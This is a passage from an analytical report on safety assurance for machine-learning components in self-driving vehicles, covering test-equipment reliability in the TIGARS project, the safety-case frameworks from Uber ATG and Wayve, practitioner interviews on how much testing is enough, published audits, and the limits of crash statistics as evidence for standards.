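The process did expose some defects. Two requirements, to recognise pedestrians of any size and of any appearance, were added only after a formal inspection of the specification found them missing. The construction worker's results call the appearance requirement into question. Testing during development also showed that the outlier detector was unreliable at close range, so the developers switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

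Since AMLAS prescribes no error rates, SMIRK's developers took most of their limits from earlier research on pedestrian crossings and examples in the AMLAS guidance. Because they did so openly, an outsider can find the mismatch between 1 and 3 per cent. Few companies are likely to be as open. The project's industrial partners were very reluctant to be named anywhere that might suggest liability, and the team had to obscure which partner had contributed what.

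### Trusting the test equipment

The TIGARS team wanted to know how well existing test methods work for systems with trained models. It had a real vehicle, the golf cart whose detector often mistook a printed car for a bed. Bloomfield and colleagues found many problems unrelated to machine learning that made the test equipment hard to trust.

The simulator could not produce full laser scanner data fast enough, so the team used only the 15 degrees on either side of straight ahead. They judged that this made no difference to their test cases. The varying delays made the tests unrepeatable, and trying to synchronise the scanner with the object detector solved only part of the problem.

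Software updates are difficult to assess without repeatable tests. Suppose the cart's stopping distance varies by a metre between identical runs, and an update seems to shorten it by half a metre. The team cannot tell from one run of each version whether the update helped. They would need many runs of both, and even then a systematic timing error could affect every run.

The laboratory caused different errors. The room was small, so the team reduced the cart's speeds and following distances in proportion. The cart's distance measurements varied much more at these shorter distances. It sometimes classified a stationary object at a safe distance as too close, and braked. It detected the printed car so rarely that tests with a vehicle ahead were almost impossible. When the laser scanner failed to detect an obstacle in the camera's blind spot, the team moved the obstacle to where the scanner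 could detect it. The scanner's log then showed that the cart should have stopped much earlier than it did, and the team had not yet found out why.

Moving the obstacle was a sensible way to continue the tests. The team also suggested removing "bed" from the detector's possible labels, since "car" often ranked next. But both changes make a test easier to pass, so a safety case should record them. Otherwise a reader would learn that the cart stopped for an obstacle, but not that it had failed to detect the same obstacle a little further to one side.

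ISO 26262 would probably require a developer to establish confidence in a simulator like this one, because an error in it could hide a defect in the vehicle. The TIGARS results suggest how a more specific standard could make that requirement useful. The developer could run the same scenarios in the simulator and on a real vehicle and report every difference. The developer could also repeat each simulated test to show how much the result varies. Neither environment would automatically count as correct, since the laboratory also caused errors.

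### Safety case frameworks at Uber and Wayve

SMIRK's safety case covers one trained component. Even arranging the argument for a whole vehicle is a large task, and some companies have worked on reusable frameworks for it. Uber's self-driving unit, Uber ATG, published a framework that Taguchi and Ishikawa (2021) compared with the standard in *Experimental Conformance Evaluation on UBER ATG Safety Case Framework with ANSI/UL 4600*.

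A framework sets out the claims a developer intends to support, so an outsider can compare them with UL 4600's clauses without seeing confidential test results. If the standard covers snow and no claim mentions weather, the outsider can spot the gap. But a framework can have a claim for every clause even if the company's evidence for those claims is weak or doesn't exist yet. The comparison can therefore show whether the company has planned a complete argument, but it can't show how safely its cars drive.

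*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applied a newer approach, called Assurance 2.0, to a system from the British company Wayve, where one of the researchers works. Wayve's system uses a single neural network for the whole driving task, the kind of design that fits ISO 26262's software rules worst. Assurance 2.0 adds "defeaters" to the usual claims, arguments and evidence. A defeater is a reason a claim might be false, and the developer must either answer it or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

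The researchers divided the safety case into three phases (requirements, testing and operation after release) and then into 15 stages. At each stage they asked whether the people, tools, methods, materials and working environment were suitable, and how the company had checked each of these. That makes ten questions per stage, so the safety case has at least 150 parts. The researchers recorded it in 15 worksheets and published three.

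The published worksheets list documents but no results. For example, the claim that suitable people carried out the tests is supported by their résumés and by reports confirming their qualifications. These documents are reasonable evidence about staffing, but they would be the same whether the car passed or failed the tests. The worksheets also have no column for defeaters, which are the main addition in Assurance 2.0.

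Chen and colleagues say that their structure ensures complete coverage of the safety arguments. It may ensure that nobody forgets a stage of development, but developers could still overlook a pedestrian in a wheelchair, because wheelchairs are not a stage or a category in the framework. The researchers acknowledge that their mostly qualitative checks are not enough for complex evidence and that they still need ways to quantify confidence. The study shows that a developer of a single-network system can organise a safety case around the development process without dividing the network into parts. It does not show how much work the framework saves, because the tool for turning the worksheets into diagrams was not yet available.

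### How engineers decide that they have tested enough

Frameworks don't specify how much evidence is sufficient, and engineers at different companies decide this differently. For *In the Driver's Seat* (July 2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. Most of the companies were large vehicle manufacturers, and each interview lasted about an hour.

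The researchers found no common threshold for sufficient evidence. One interviewee compared results with requirements set before the tests began. Others looked at how many kinds of scenario they had covered, or released software in stages with a mileage target for each. Two said they relied partly on experience when the numbers were inconclusive. Two also mentioned time and money, and the researchers note that these constraints can force teams to accept known limitations.

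Two interviewees said they kept collecting driving data until they had enough and the vehicle's behaviour remained consistent with their expectations. This approach works badly for rare failures, because the results can look stable until the fault first appears.

One interviewee treated certification tests as a minimum and human driving statistics as a stricter benchmark. Another used structured safety arguments but still found it hard to say what "safe enough" meant for the whole vehicle. The practitioners reported no generally effective way to set acceptance criteria or to argue that a learned system is safe. They had more success with narrower problems, such as finding new scenarios or making simulators more realistic.

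They had some of the same difficulties as the TIGARS team. Critical failures sometimes happened once and never again under the same conditions, and nobody had a general solution. A model could also behave differently after engineers compressed it for the car's computer, so they had to repeat the simulations. This supports requiring evidence about the version that runs in the car.

Practitioners in the study said that they lack agreed criteria, which is the problem specific standards are meant to solve. The study gives weaker evidence that such standards would solve it. Some interviewees wanted common standards and benchmarks, and one pointed out that companies rarely publish comparable results. But interviewees also described choosing tests to suit the function, the road conditions and the maturity of the system, which a single fixed list of tests would make harder. Agreed definitions and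 reporting rules would meet both needs better than one threshold for every vehicle.

Song and colleagues interviewed nine people, too few to represent an industry, and seven of them came from the researchers' own contacts. The researchers also relied on the interviewees' accounts and did not inspect test records. If people tend to describe their employer's procedures favourably, actual practice may be less orderly than the study suggests.

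### Published audits

Waymo (2025) reported that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had spent several months auditing its safety case and remote assistance programmes. Waymo said it was the first autonomous driving company to complete independent audits of both. According to EVMagz, the auditors judged the safety case programme against ISO 15026-2, an international standard for systems and software assurance, and against an industry consortium's best practice for assessing safety cases.

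In March 2026 TÜV SÜD also issued a formal recommendation for Mobileye's safety management system for Level 4 vehicles. It assessed the system against the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, according to S&P Global's *TÜV SÜD issues formal recommendation for Mobileye safety management system*. The freight company Einride has announced an outside review too. According to EVMagz, the review covers the company's procedures for managing safety, including how it evaluates changes, and not a particular release of its hardware or software.

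These announcements identify the auditor, what it examined and, for Waymo and Mobileye, the documents it audited against, which did not include UL 4600 or ISO/PAS 8800. Einride says it develops its technology in accordance with UL 4600, but a company's description of its own work is weaker evidence than an assessor's finding.

An audit of procedures is still useful because an auditor can discover, before anyone is hurt, that a company has no reliable way to investigate a near miss. But an audit announced in March provides little evidence about a model that the company retrains in June.

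Even a published finding of conformity with UL 4600 might not reveal a detector's error rates. This is because assessments emphasise whether the safety case is "reasonably complete and well formed", according to the 2020 edition's scope as reproduced by ANSI. Audit reports would be more informative if they included the software version, the number and severity of the auditors' objections, and the changes the company made in response. A list of corrected faults would be direct evidence that applying the standard exposes defects, and a company could describe most of these faults without disclosing its designs.

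### Why crash records cannot credit a standard

A record of few crashes may be good evidence that a company's vehicles are safe, provided that the mileage is large enough and the comparison is fair. It doesn't prove that the standards the company follows work, because the company's many other safety measures could be responsible.

Waymo (2020) describes the many safety measures the company uses together. It buys certified vehicles with redundant brakes and steering, adds its own laser scanners, radars and cameras, and tests the software in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. It also manages fatigue among its test drivers and uses remote staff to assist vehicles. Before each new kind of deployment, managers review the results of all these methods and use their own judgement. Waymo discusses UL 4600 and several other approaches and finds none of them sufficient alone. If its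 cars crash less often than human drivers, any of these measures could be responsible.

Comparing two companies does not solve the problem. Suppose Company A follows a standard and has 20 serious crashes in 20 million miles, while Company B does not follow it and has 30 in the same distance. A's rate is a third lower, but if A drives on streets where crashes are a third less common, that would explain the whole difference. The gap could also be due to chance, since two equally safe companies would differ by at least this much about one time in five.

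More driving would reduce the role of chance but not the other differences between the companies. A company that adopts a demanding voluntary standard probably already has more safety engineers, more money or more cautious managers than one that doesn't, so it might have had fewer crashes even without the standard. Comparing the same company before and after adoption avoids this problem, but its software, sensors and routes change at the same time.

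A mandatory rule with a fixed starting date, such as the planned UN requirements for night tests of pedestrian braking, would be easier to evaluate. Researchers could compare night-time pedestrian crashes involving car models approved shortly before and after the rule takes effect. They could use daylight crashes to check whether the newer models had become safer for other reasons. The estimate would be too low if carmakers improved their systems in anticipation of the rule, but it would still be better evidence of the rule's effect than any single company's crash record.
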